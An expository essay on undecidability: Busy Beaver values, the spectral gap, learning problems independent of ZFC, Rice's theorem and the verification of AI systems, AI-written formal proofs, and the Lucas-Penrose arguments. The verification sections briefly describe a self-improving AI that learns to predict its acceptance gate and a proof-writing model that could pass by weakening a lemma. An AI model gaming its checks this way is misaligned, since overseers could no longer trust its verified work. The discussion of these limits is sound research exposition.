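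The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Tibor Radó, who introduced the numbers in 1962, wrote a year later that finding the fourth seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady found it, and predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth to be 47,176,870. An online collaboration proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which covers 181,385,789 machines. The proof-checking program Coq has verified it. General-purpose programs handled nearly all of the machines, but 13 needed individual proofs. One of those enters its loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

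"This machine never halts" is a universal claim, and many famous conjectures have this form. A 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Blanchard and colleagues also mention a 15-state machine for a conjecture by Paul Erdős and a 744-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly record of work on these problems, lists a September preprint that reduces the Riemann hypothesis machine to 120 states.

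The 745-state machine that ZFC cannot prove to run forever is no longer the smallest known. According to bbchallenge, the record fell to 432 states in August 2025 and to 215 on 21 October 2026. The 215-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, and its program is a table with 430 entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. If ZFC could prove the true value of BB(215), it could also prove that this machine runs forever, because simulating the machine for that many steps would show that it hadn't stopped. So if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove the true value. Peano arithmetic is weaker than ZFC, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever either.

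The smallest n for which ZFC cannot determine BB(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20, and later considered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether it might be as low as about 7. Whatever the exact value, unprovable truths don't have to be complicated.

Knowing BB(n) would let us decide whether a given n-state machine halts on a blank tape, because a machine that runs for more than BB(n) steps never halts. But at n = 6 the number of steps is already too large for this to be useful. Blanchard and colleagues report a six-state machine that halts after more steps than a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 2s. An agent with a deadline can instead run the machine until the deadline to see whether it halts in time.

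Other six-state machines look hard for reasons unrelated to logic. One of them, Antihydra, starts from 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2 and rounding down. It halts if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, like heads and tails, halting becomes less likely the longer the sequence goes on. Nobody knows how to prove that it never halts. Aaronson gives similar examples of statements with strong statistical reasons for belief but no proof, including the conjecture that all ten digits are equally common in π. An agent that needed Antihydra to keep running could act on the high probability that it will, whether or not a proof exists.

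### Materials with an undecidable property

The next case comes from physics. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether it has a spectral gap, which is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) considered particles on a square grid that interact only with their neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. They proved that no algorithm can determine from the rule, in every case, whether the system has a gap. They also proved that for any consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms, there are particular rules for which the theory can prove neither that the system has a gap nor that it doesn't.

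The proof builds the halting problem into the material. For each number n there is a rule under which the lowest-energy state encodes the history of a universal Turing machine running on input n. A non-repeating pattern of tiles divides the grid into squares of larger and larger sizes, with a copy of the computation along one edge of each. The material has a gap if and only if the machine halts, because every square with enough room for the whole computation then adds a little energy, and together these additions open the gap.

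This theorem is about a grid that grows without limit. For a grid of fixed size, the energies come from a finite table of numbers, and a computer can in principle calculate them to any desired precision. Every real sample of a material is finite, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

Cubitt and colleagues reply that physicists usually study large systems by extrapolating from small ones, and that this fails for their models. A system can look gapless as it grows until, at some threshold size, a gap suddenly appears, and no algorithm can compute that size from the rule. So an AI that designs a material by simulating a few hundred particles could in principle be wrong about the full-sized sample. The answer for that sample is provable, but the calculation may take far too long, so the obstacle is computing time.

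The researchers also described their models as "highly artificial" and did not know whether the result survives small changes to the rule. They could not show that any famous open problem about gaps, such as Haldane's 1983 conjecture about certain chains of particles, is independent.

A 2020 paper extended the undecidability result to particles in a line. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) showed that the construction relies on two contributions to the energy that cancel exactly. Adding a certain extra term at every site, however weak, breaks this cancellation. We can then determine whether there is a gap by checking chains up to a fixed length, which depends on the strength of the extra term but not on the Turing machine's input.

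Since real materials have imperfections, this makes the one-dimensional result seem to depend on perfect tuning. The grid result may be more stable. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia leave open whether it is also unstable, but they don't expect a comparably simple change to break it, because the tile pattern is so rigid.

### Learning problems that ZFC leaves open

Machine learning also has an example. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees random numbers between 0 and 1 from an unknown source, which produces only numbers from some countable set the learner doesn't know. The learner has to name a finite set that captures nearly all of the source's probability. It must succeed with high probability whatever the source is, using a number of examples fixed in advance. Such a learner exists if the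 continuum hypothesis is true, but ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that one exists. The journal version appeared in 2019 as "Learnability can be undecidable".

If the continuum hypothesis is true, we can order the real numbers so that the numbers before any given one form a countable set, which we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Given any three real numbers, let z be the one that comes last in this order. The other two are then on the numbered list of numbers before z. We keep z and whichever of the two is further down that list, and discard the third. From the two we kept, we can recover a finite set containing all three, made up of z and every number on its list down to the other one we kept. Ben-David and colleagues proved that for a wide family of problems, a learner exists exactly when this kind of compression is possible.

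No computer could follow this recipe, because it needs an ordering of all the real numbers. But the problem is easy for a computer, because it stores only finitely many digits of each number. The learner can list every number the computer can store and output everything on the list up to the furthest number it has seen. Elementary mathematics is enough to prove that, with 500 examples, the chance that it misses more than 1% of the probability is below 0.7%.

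Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, points out that "undecidable" in the journal title means independent of ZFC. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) uses the word in the computer-science sense. It proves, without using the continuum, that in several standard models of learning it is in general undecidable whether a learner can complete the task. The paper adds that people can usually choose which class of hypotheses to use, so they can choose one they already know to be learnable.

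In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) found another independent case, in learning from positive examples only. Medical records, for example, list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely certify that somebody doesn't have it. They constructed a class of hypotheses for which ZFC does not settle whether any deterministic learner can succeed if it has to choose its answer from the class. The class needs an uncountable domain, so large that infinitely many infinite sizes are smaller. For countable domains, they give a criterion that ZFC proves correct.

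An AI in this position could avoid the problem even more easily by choosing at random, because a learner that does so provably succeeds on the same class.

### AI systems and open problems in 2026

If many useful questions were independent, we might expect AI systems to get stuck on them as they take on harder mathematics. The busy beaver project is a good place to check this, because every problem in it is about whether a particular machine halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the number of solved six-state machines rose clearly in September 2026, and the growing use of AI was a large factor. The number of unsolved machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 964 on 8 September to 797 on 30 September. One contributor also claimed to have solved 21 of the last 60 machines with two states and five symbols, using GPT-6 and an AI system called Aristotle.

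AI systems have also helped to find independent statements. In September, somebody claimed to have used GPT-6 Astra to build a 387-state machine that ZFC cannot prove runs forever, and then reduced it to 256 states. The same person reached 254 states on 13 October, and bbchallenge lists a formal proof for that machine that another contributor wrote with Claude. Six days later, Elliot Glazer used ChatGPT to reach 230 states. The current record of 215 states also has a formal proof written with Claude's help.

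Nobody seems to have traced the failure to settle any of the 797 unsolved six-state Turing machines to independence from ZFC. If someone had shown that one of them runs forever but that ZFC cannot prove it, bbchallenge's page would list 6, not 215, as the upper bound on the smallest number of states for which ZFC cannot determine the busy beaver value.

This is weak evidence, though. When an AI fails to find a proof, we can't tell whether no proof exists, every proof is very long, or it missed a short one. Universal claims such as Goldbach's conjecture raise a further difficulty, because they must be true if they are independent. Anyone who showed that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic would also have shown that it is true, which would settle the conjecture. So we should not expect to find open universal problems that are known to be independent, even if many are.

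Mathematicians also tend to work on questions they hope to answer, and a test with known answers includes only questions that someone could settle. The six-state machines are a fairer sample because the project lists all of them, whether or not anyone finds them interesting. But those that people and AI systems have solved so far are presumably the easier ones, and if independence does start at around seven states, success with six-state machines is weak evidence about larger ones.

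## Undecidable program behaviour and the verification of AI systems

An AI system is a program that people may rely on, so before running it they would like to know that it will never do certain things. Rice's theorem seems to be an obstacle, because it shows that no program can decide a behavioural property correctly in every case. "Never deletes the patient records" and "performs better than the current version" are both such properties. So no procedure can decide for every AI whether it is safe even in the narrow sense of never deleting the records, or for every proposed change to an AI whether the change improves it.

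### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

We can prove one case of the theorem in a few lines. Suppose a hospital has a verifier V, which reads the text of any program and always outputs a correct verdict: "safe" if that program will never delete the patient records, and "unsafe" if it will. We could then write a program D that does the following:

1. Reconstruct the text of D.
2. Run V on this text.
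3. If V outputs "safe", delete the records. If V outputs "unsafe", stop without touching them.

If V outputs "safe", D deletes the records, and if V outputs "unsafe", D leaves them alone. V is wrong about D either way, so no such verifier exists.

D carries out step 1 using a template of its instructions with a gap in it, which it fills with a quotation of the template. It can't contain a full copy of its own text, because it would then have to be longer than itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this method works in any general-purpose programming language. The proof also works for other behavioural properties, as long as one program has the property and another lacks it. D then imitates whichever of the two makes the verdict false.

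*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the more common proof, which uses the halting problem. The proof constructs a program that first runs some machine on some input and shows the behaviour in question only if that run ends, so a verifier for the behaviour would also determine whether the machine halts. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Nobody can certify this program as safe today, although it performed no forbidden action in a test of a million steps.

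V fails on D, but another verifier may classify D correctly. By the theorem, every verifier fails on some program, but they need not all fail on the same one.

### Does this rule out guarantees?

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys several dozen impossibility results and groups them by cause. It classes Gödel's, Turing's, Rice's and Löb's theorems as limits of deduction. The other groups are limits of induction (many models fit the same finite experience), indistinguishability (different inner workings produce the same data), trade-offs between goals, and computations too large to carry out.

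Two of the AI safety results that Brcic and Yampolskiy list are corollaries of Rice's theorem. "Uncontainability" means that nobody can always recognise in advance that a superintelligence intends harm and stop it. "Unverifiability" covers limits on checking proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. They conclude that nobody can prove with complete certainty that an AI is safe, because deduction has limits and because we do not know the axioms of the physical world. They accept that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but do not say how high a probability is enough.

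They also mark several of the weaker entries as unproven. They point out that one argument for the "uncontrollability" of AI would equally show that people cannot control themselves, and they take this as a sign that the notion of control needs more work.

Rice's theorem doesn't support the general conclusion, because it rules out a method that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular one. A program with no access to the patient records will never delete them, and reading its text may be enough to prove this. The point about physics is correct, but it applies equally to bridges and has nothing to do with undecidability. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves the narrower claim that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy a given standard. It recommends building systems with guarantees from the ground up, in which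 case the AI is no longer arbitrary.

### Gates for systems that improve themselves

A system that rewrites itself can't avoid the problem as easily, since it has to judge whatever changes come up. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automated gate that receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always halts with "accept" or "reject". In practice the gate might be a test suite, or a second model that reviews the change. Each program has a true score, which need not be computable, and q is an improvement if its score is higher than p's. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

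No gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else, even with a very simple score. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts with output 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Start with a program p that scores 0, and let q be a program that runs the gate on p and q, outputs 0 if the gate accepts q, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a program that scores no better than p, and if it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement. This is the same construction as D, and Moser and colleagues say the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

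Their theorem about search is less obvious. Suppose the gate doesn't have to judge every proposal and only has to pick an improvement from a list, if the list contains one. This is still impossible in general, even if the gate can read the program that generates the list. Let the first proposal be a program that runs the gate on this same list and outputs 0 if the gate picks the first proposal and 1 if it does anything else. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the gate picks the first proposal, which then scores 0, or a copy of p, it has failed to find an improvement. If it picks nothing, it has missed the first proposal, which then scores 1.

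Randomizing the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins and, for every proposal, gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. If the gate always halts, a program could go through all possible sequences of coin flips, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and take the more likely answer. This program would be a deterministic gate that is always right, which we know is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to construct a proposal that the gate misjudges, but such a proposal still exists, and a system that sees which of its proposals are accepted can learn to predict the gate.

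Moser and colleagues make the problem decidable by limiting each program to T steps and capping the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate can then run every proposal and pick one that scores higher than p within the limits. A proposal can no longer run the gate and do the opposite of the gate's answer, because the gate takes more than T steps to run. The limits can be different for each case, as long as the gate can compute them in advance.

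The same approach works for agents that interact with an environment if the conditions that made plans with a deadline checkable hold, the rewards are also known fractions, and the agent has limited computing time at each step. But going through every possible history soon becomes as impractical as testing every plan.

### What a time limit costs

A verifier can always determine whether a program performs a forbidden action within a time limit by running the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier that is never wrong cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. If it were, a program could run the verifier on itself and still have time to do the opposite of what the verifier predicted. He tried this with eight verifiers and time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. A verifier that simulated the program for half the limit finished after 513 of 1,024 steps, and the program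 written to defeat it performed the forbidden action at step 515. Only the verifier that simulated the program for the whole limit was right about the program written to defeat it. So checking a program before running it, if the check must always be right, may take about as long as running the program in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do no damage.

A time limit also changes what the gate measures. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that each raise the score within the limit but lower the true score. For example, an AI that can do all of ten tasks but takes slightly longer than the limit on each has a score of 0 within the limit and a true score of 10. The first update makes the AI fast enough at one task but unable to do another, so the gate measures an improvement from 0 to 1 while the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, the AI does five tasks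 within the limit and cannot do the other five, so both scores are 5.

This example involves no self-reference and no attempt to fool the gate. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss, because it would count the slow successes.

### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

The contradiction in the argument about D arises because V has to output "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose V may also output "unknown", and D stops without touching the records in that case too. If V is never wrong when it gives a verdict, it must output "unknown" for D, and D is in fact safe. The hospital can refuse to run any program that V has not certified as safe. Because of undecidability, it will reject some safe programs, including D and some useful ones, but it will never run a program that deletes the records.

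Every sound verifier fails to certify infinitely many safe programs, and some of these programs are not much longer than the verifier. Pérez-Acle built one such program for each of four simple verifiers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. Each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its verifier.

Programs not designed to cause trouble are easier to judge. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Running each program for just eight steps missed up to 30% of these cases among the longest programs, but 64 steps missed only two in the whole sample and 128 missed none. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour he could not establish. The results support his view that the theorem is an obstacle with adversarial programs but rarely with typical ones. However, the programs had at most 24 instructions, and an AI that has learned what its reviewer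 accepts is closer to the adversarial case than a random program is.

Designers can also choose programs that are easy to verify. In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, described how an AI might do this when it replaces its own method of choosing actions. He thought the problem of proving an arbitrary new method better than the old one was probably undecidable, but the AI can pick a method it knows how to analyse. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and list which pieces can lead to which.

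We can try this on a water tank that overflows above 100 litres. A controller reads the level once a minute. If the reading is below 60 litres, it opens the inlet for a minute, which adds at most 20 litres. Otherwise it opens the drain for a minute, which removes at most 20 litres. Above 90 litres the sensor breaks and reads 0, so the controller would open the inlet when the tank is nearly full. The tank starts with 30 litres, and we want to know whether it can ever overflow.

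The level can take infinitely many values and there is no deadline, so we cannot run through all the cases. But four pieces are enough:

| Level in litres | What the controller does | Possible levels a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Low (below 60) | Fills | Low, middle |
| Middle (60 to just under 80) | Drains | Low, middle |
| High (80 to 100) | Drains up to 90, fills above 90 | Middle, high, overflow |
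| Overflow (above 100) | Too late | Overflow |

The table is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a list of permitted moves. To check it, we start with "low" and keep adding every state we can reach. We reach only "low" and "middle", which proves in four lines that the tank never overflows, however long the system runs.

The table over-approximates the tank by listing a move from one piece to another whenever some level in the first can lead to some level in the second. It can therefore include routes the real tank could never take, but it never leaves out a real one. If we combine "middle" and "high" into one piece from 60 to 100 litres, the table shows a route from "low" to this piece and on to "overflow". The tank can't follow this route, because it always enters the piece below 80 litres and overflows only from above 90. With this coarser table, a careful verifier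 has to output "unknown", but a finer division lets it reach an answer.

Steinhardt expected the objection that an AI limited to such analysable methods would be severely hampered. He replied that these techniques had been extraordinarily successful with fairly complex systems. Benja Fallenstein disagreed with him about whether Löb's theorem would be an obstacle, but agreed that undecidability doesn't make program analysis hopeless.

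### Software with machine-checked proofs

Engineers already use both ideas. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for example, accepts an extension only if it can prove that the extension is safe. With proof-carrying code, the supplier finds the proof and the recipient only checks it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), provably correct software is used in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers, but remains rare in production systems.

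Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, attribute the difficulty of verifying software to the work of writing the proofs. CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, has been in development for roughly 20 years. Some of the hardest proofs concern programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, because a proof has to cover every order in which the parts might act. Iris is a large library for such proofs, written for the proof checker Coq, and proving one non-trivial lemma in it can take an expert hours or days.

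AI has considerably reduced the human work this takes. Earlier systems for Coq proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests. Kan and colleagues removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core parts of Iris and gave the lemmas to Claude Opus 4.7, running in an ordinary coding tool. Coq checked each attempt, and if it failed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to 30 times. The model proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days, and the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. Many of the lemmas are simple, but at an average of an hour each, a person would need about two years of full-time work to prove them all.

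The model also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of the Rust programming language's standard library, and all 318 in a library where an earlier AI system had proved barely one in eight.

The original proofs were public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues respond that its proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases. They also gave the model 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into another proof language, Lean. These lemmas had Coq proofs but no Lean proofs, and the model proved them all. A more serious limitation is that people had already written the definitions and lemmas and arranged them so that each follows from earlier ones, which is a large part of the work of verifying a new program.

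*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how an AI, guided by a person, produced one large connected proof for a compiler rather than separate lemmas. An earlier study that the report cites covered only 38% of a sample of theorems from a verified file system.

A small conventional program checks such proofs, so we don't have to trust the AI that writes them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model in this role as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates". But the checker establishes only that the proof proves the statement in the file. Kan and colleagues had to add a separate check that the model had not deleted or weakened the lemma, since a file with an easier lemma would also have passed.

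### Networks and the wording of the property

Easier proofs help with programs that people designed to be verified. The strongest AI systems today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody chose those numbers to make proofs easy.

Any question about the outputs of a single pass through a neural network is decidable, because the network does a fixed number of arithmetic operations and has finitely many possible inputs. The main difficulty is the number of inputs. Even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^1888 possible versions. If the network runs in a loop with unlimited memory, or writes and runs its own programs, Rice's theorem applies to the whole system.

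Over-approximation avoids going through all the inputs, but it can be too coarse to be useful. Suppose two parts of a network both compute the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the next part subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Errors like this can build up from layer to layer until the verifier outputs "unknown" for nearly everything.

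A designer can sometimes verify a small program around the network instead of the network itself. In the tank example, a network could control the valves in any way while the level is below 60 litres, and a simple controller could take over at 60 litres or more and drain the tank. The first two lines of the table still hold, because no setting of the valves adds more than 20 litres a minute. So we can prove that the tank never overflows without knowing anything about the network. This works because the simple controller can detect the danger from one number and has a safe response to it. There is no such number or response for an AI that gives medical advice or writes software for other people to run.

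The number of good programs a verifier rejects also depends on the property. Pérez-Acle applied sound methods to all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language. The methods certified 98.2% of the programs for the rule against a forbidden action, but only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could establish for a rule against leaking a secret. The leak rule requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. If one run has published something and the other has not, the second run may just be slow, so even a leak can be impossible to confirm by watching. He suggests wording rules, where possible, in terms of visible actions, such as calling an audit function before the program acts.

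Some requirements are hard to specify. "Never deletes the patient records" is precise, but it permits a program to overwrite every record with blanks, or to encrypt them and lose the key. We can add these cases to the rule once we think of them. Nobody has a definition of "never harms a patient" that a program could check, and a valid proof about a poor substitute would be of little use. This difficulty doesn't come from Gödel's or Turing's results, since even a machine that could answer every question about every program would need somebody to tell it which question to answer.

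## Whether humans escape limits that bind machines

No program can verify every other program, and no single theory settles all of arithmetic. If these limits apply to machines but not to people, there is always some truth that a person can know and a given AI cannot, and incompleteness puts a ceiling on AI below human ability. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in four steps that a mind cannot be a machine:

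1. Every machine corresponds to some theory F, and the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of F.
2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine cannot produce G as true.
3. A human can see that G is true.
4. So the human is not that machine.

The argument applies to any proposed machine, so Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

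### Machines that withdraw their mistakes

Lucas defends the first step by pointing out that a machine has finitely many parts, and so a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. If we write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, a record of the machine's run is a proof. He allows the machine to make random choices, such as which theorem to prove next, but only between valid steps.

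This describes a machine that outputs only theorems, unlike an AI that guesses or learns from experience. Turing (1950) expected that a machine drawing conclusions from experience would sometimes get them wrong. Taken together, such a machine's outputs may well contain a contradiction, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent theories.

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that the machine might adopt the negation of G, which is false but never leads to a contradiction. He added that if the machine chooses its axioms by a definite rule, we can apply Gödel's method to that rule and find a new sentence the machine cannot assert.

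But a very simple program gets around both replies. G is a universal claim, namely that no proof of a certain kind exists. The program accepts every universal claim until a finite computation refutes it. It never withdraws a true claim, and it eventually withdraws every false one, so in the long run it is right about the Gödel sentence of every theory. Gödel's method doesn't apply to the claims the program keeps forever, because no program can list them. The program can't determine at any given moment which claims it will have to withdraw, but people who believe that ZFC is consistent can't rule out having to withdraw that belief either.

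### Seeing that the sentence is true

The main problem is in the third step. Gödel's theorem shows that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F itself proves this conditional, so the machine can prove it as easily as a person can. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Hilary Putnam in 1960 and reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail. McCarthy's *Normativity and Mechanism* also describes Putnam's response as the one most people regard as decisive.

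People have good reasons to think that some theories, such as Peano arithmetic, are consistent, but Lucas needs such reasons for any theory an opponent might name. Suppose the opponent names Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, Peano arithmetic can refute it with a counterexample, so the new theory is inconsistent and its Gödel sentence is false. If the conjecture is true, the new theory is sound and its Gödel sentence is true. So anyone who could simply see whether this Gödel sentence is true could also see whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody can do.

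Lucas accepts that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but thinks informal arguments can make it reasonable to believe that a system is consistent. This seems right, but a machine can use informal arguments too. An AI uses one when it bets that M will run forever because nobody has found a contradiction in F. Only a machine that accepts nothing but proofs in F can't use such arguments.

A machine could also keep adding Gödel sentences as axioms, much as in Turing's sequence of theories. Lucas answers that even after infinitely many additions, there is a further sentence that the machine lacks and a mind can see to be true. But people have no infallible way to tell whether a description picks out a later stage of such a sequence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas had given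 no reason to think he could recognise all the truths that this process yields. Lucas replied that he needs only one sentence per machine. That is true, but he must be able to find one for any machine he is given.

Paul Benacerraf made a related objection in 1967, that each of us may be a machine but unable to find out which one, because the program is too complicated for us to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help work out the Gödel sentence. They could, since writing it down is mechanical once we have the program. But writing it down doesn't establish whether the theory is consistent, which is much harder to find out for a theory that complicated.

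Some philosophers still defend the argument. In *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines*, Wright (1995) regards Benacerraf's objection as misconceived. He also thinks an intuitionist, who holds that a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it, can answer Putnam.

### Are people consistent?

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so the second step of the argument would not apply to them. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them, and that a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything.

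A person with two contradictory beliefs doesn't go on to believe that they live on Mars, even though in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. This suggests that people don't apply every rule of logic to everything they believe. A machine doesn't have to do so either, and it can also retract its mistakes.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that Gödel's theorem applies to people only if they reason entirely by formal rules and without mistakes. He thinks psychological experiments contradict both assumptions. In experiments on estimating magnitudes, for example, a third of the participants gave answers wrong by roughly 30,000%. We can believe that arithmetic is consistent without believing that people are. Charlesworth compares this to chess, where the rules ensure that two pieces never stand on the same square,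 but the players can still make mistakes.

### Turing's reply to the "mathematical objection"

Turing discussed this kind of argument eleven years before Lucas's paper. He imagined asking a machine that answers yes-or-no questions whether another machine, described in full, will ever answer "yes" to anything. If the described machine is related to the first in a certain simple way, the first machine answers wrongly or never answers.

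Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He granted that we feel superior when a machine answers a question wrongly, but he didn't think this meant much, because people often give wrong answers too. He added that we would have beaten only one machine, and that others might be cleverer than we are.

Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He conceded that the question on which the machine fails is "rather niggling, even trivial", but even one small difference would show that they are not the same.

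Even a small difference between humans and machines would require a limit that people don't share. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula" to show that people do share it. Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts the sentence, but everyone else can assert it consistently. A machine can print it too, and nobody would conclude from this that the machine has a mathematical insight Lucas lacks.

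### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas waits for an opponent to name a machine, but Penrose tries to derive a contradiction from the mere assumption that a mathematician is one. Following a summary by David Chalmers, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument roughly like this:

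1. A mathematician assumes that a theory F captures all her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so F is sound. If we add to F the statement that F captures her reasoning, the result, F′, is sound too.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ does not prove this sentence, but on her assumption it captures everything she can know.

This is a contradiction, so Penrose rejects the assumption that F captures her reasoning.

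Chalmers thinks the second step is the weakest, because a reasoner's claim to know that her own reasoning is sound seems to lead to a contradiction even without the assumption that she is a machine. If so, we can reject that claim and keep the assumption.

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes. His claim concerns only what they regard as "unassailably" true, and he thinks they can correct their other errors by their own standards. Drew McDermott found this too vague. He pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, whose error nobody found until 1890. Many competent mathematicians presumably had no doubts about the proof before then. If what they accept can turn out to be wrong, the mathematician in the argument doesn't know that F is sound.

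Penrose also argues that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that explaining it will require new physics. Critics reply that the brain is too warm for such effects to matter. But even if Penrose is right, his argument limits only computers, and engineers might learn to build other systems that use the same physics. Lucas accepted that someone might one day build a system out of "valves and relays" complicated enough to answer its own Gödel question. He would call it a mind and not a machine, but the name would not change what it could do.

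### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. He had in mind problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

Suppose a machine could list everything that people could ever prove, and that all of it is true. These statements would then form a consistent theory. By the second incompleteness theorem, the theory does not prove its own consistency, so no human could ever prove it either, even though it is true. Therefore, if people can in principle settle every mathematical question, no machine can list everything they could prove.

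Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. This is a philosophical reason, and he recognised that the incompleteness theorems are compatible both with his view and with the existence of questions humans can never answer. If such questions exist, humans have the same kind of limit as machines.

Charlesworth points out that even this weaker argument requires human reasoning to be error-free. He proposes a different result without that requirement. Under it, either no computation can reproduce human cognition or people have a "blind spot" in what they can understand about their own cognition. The result also applies to machines.

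### Accurate systems that people trust

More recently, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper in the 2026 proceedings of the FORC conference, used similar reasoning to prove something narrower. They don't claim that humans can outdo every AI. They prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accurate:** the system may output "don't know", but every answer it gives is correct.
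- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate, whether because of a proof, because of tests or by mistake.
- **Human-level:** if a human has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

One of their tasks is to determine whether a program halts on every input. For any AI system A, they construct a program K whose input is a program P together with a record of a run of A. K does the following:

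1. Check whether the record shows a genuine run of A on P that ended with the verdict that P always halts. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Otherwise, run P on this same input, and output something different from what P outputs.

If A is accurate, K always halts. The check in step 1 always ends, and K reaches step 2 only if A has certified that P halts, so P does halt.

But if A certified K, we could give K its own text and the record of the run in which A certified it. K would then run itself on that same input and have to output something different from its own output. This is impossible, so K would never halt, and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never certifies K, although anyone who trusts A has a short proof that K always halts.

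Panigrahy and Sharan extend this to planning by treating the states of a running program as positions and its steps as moves, so that reaching the goal means the program halts. In another version, the system must determine whether one point in a finite network can be reached from another. If the network has a trillion points, an accurate system may need almost a trillion steps to find out, but someone who trusts the system can prove the answer in a few lines.

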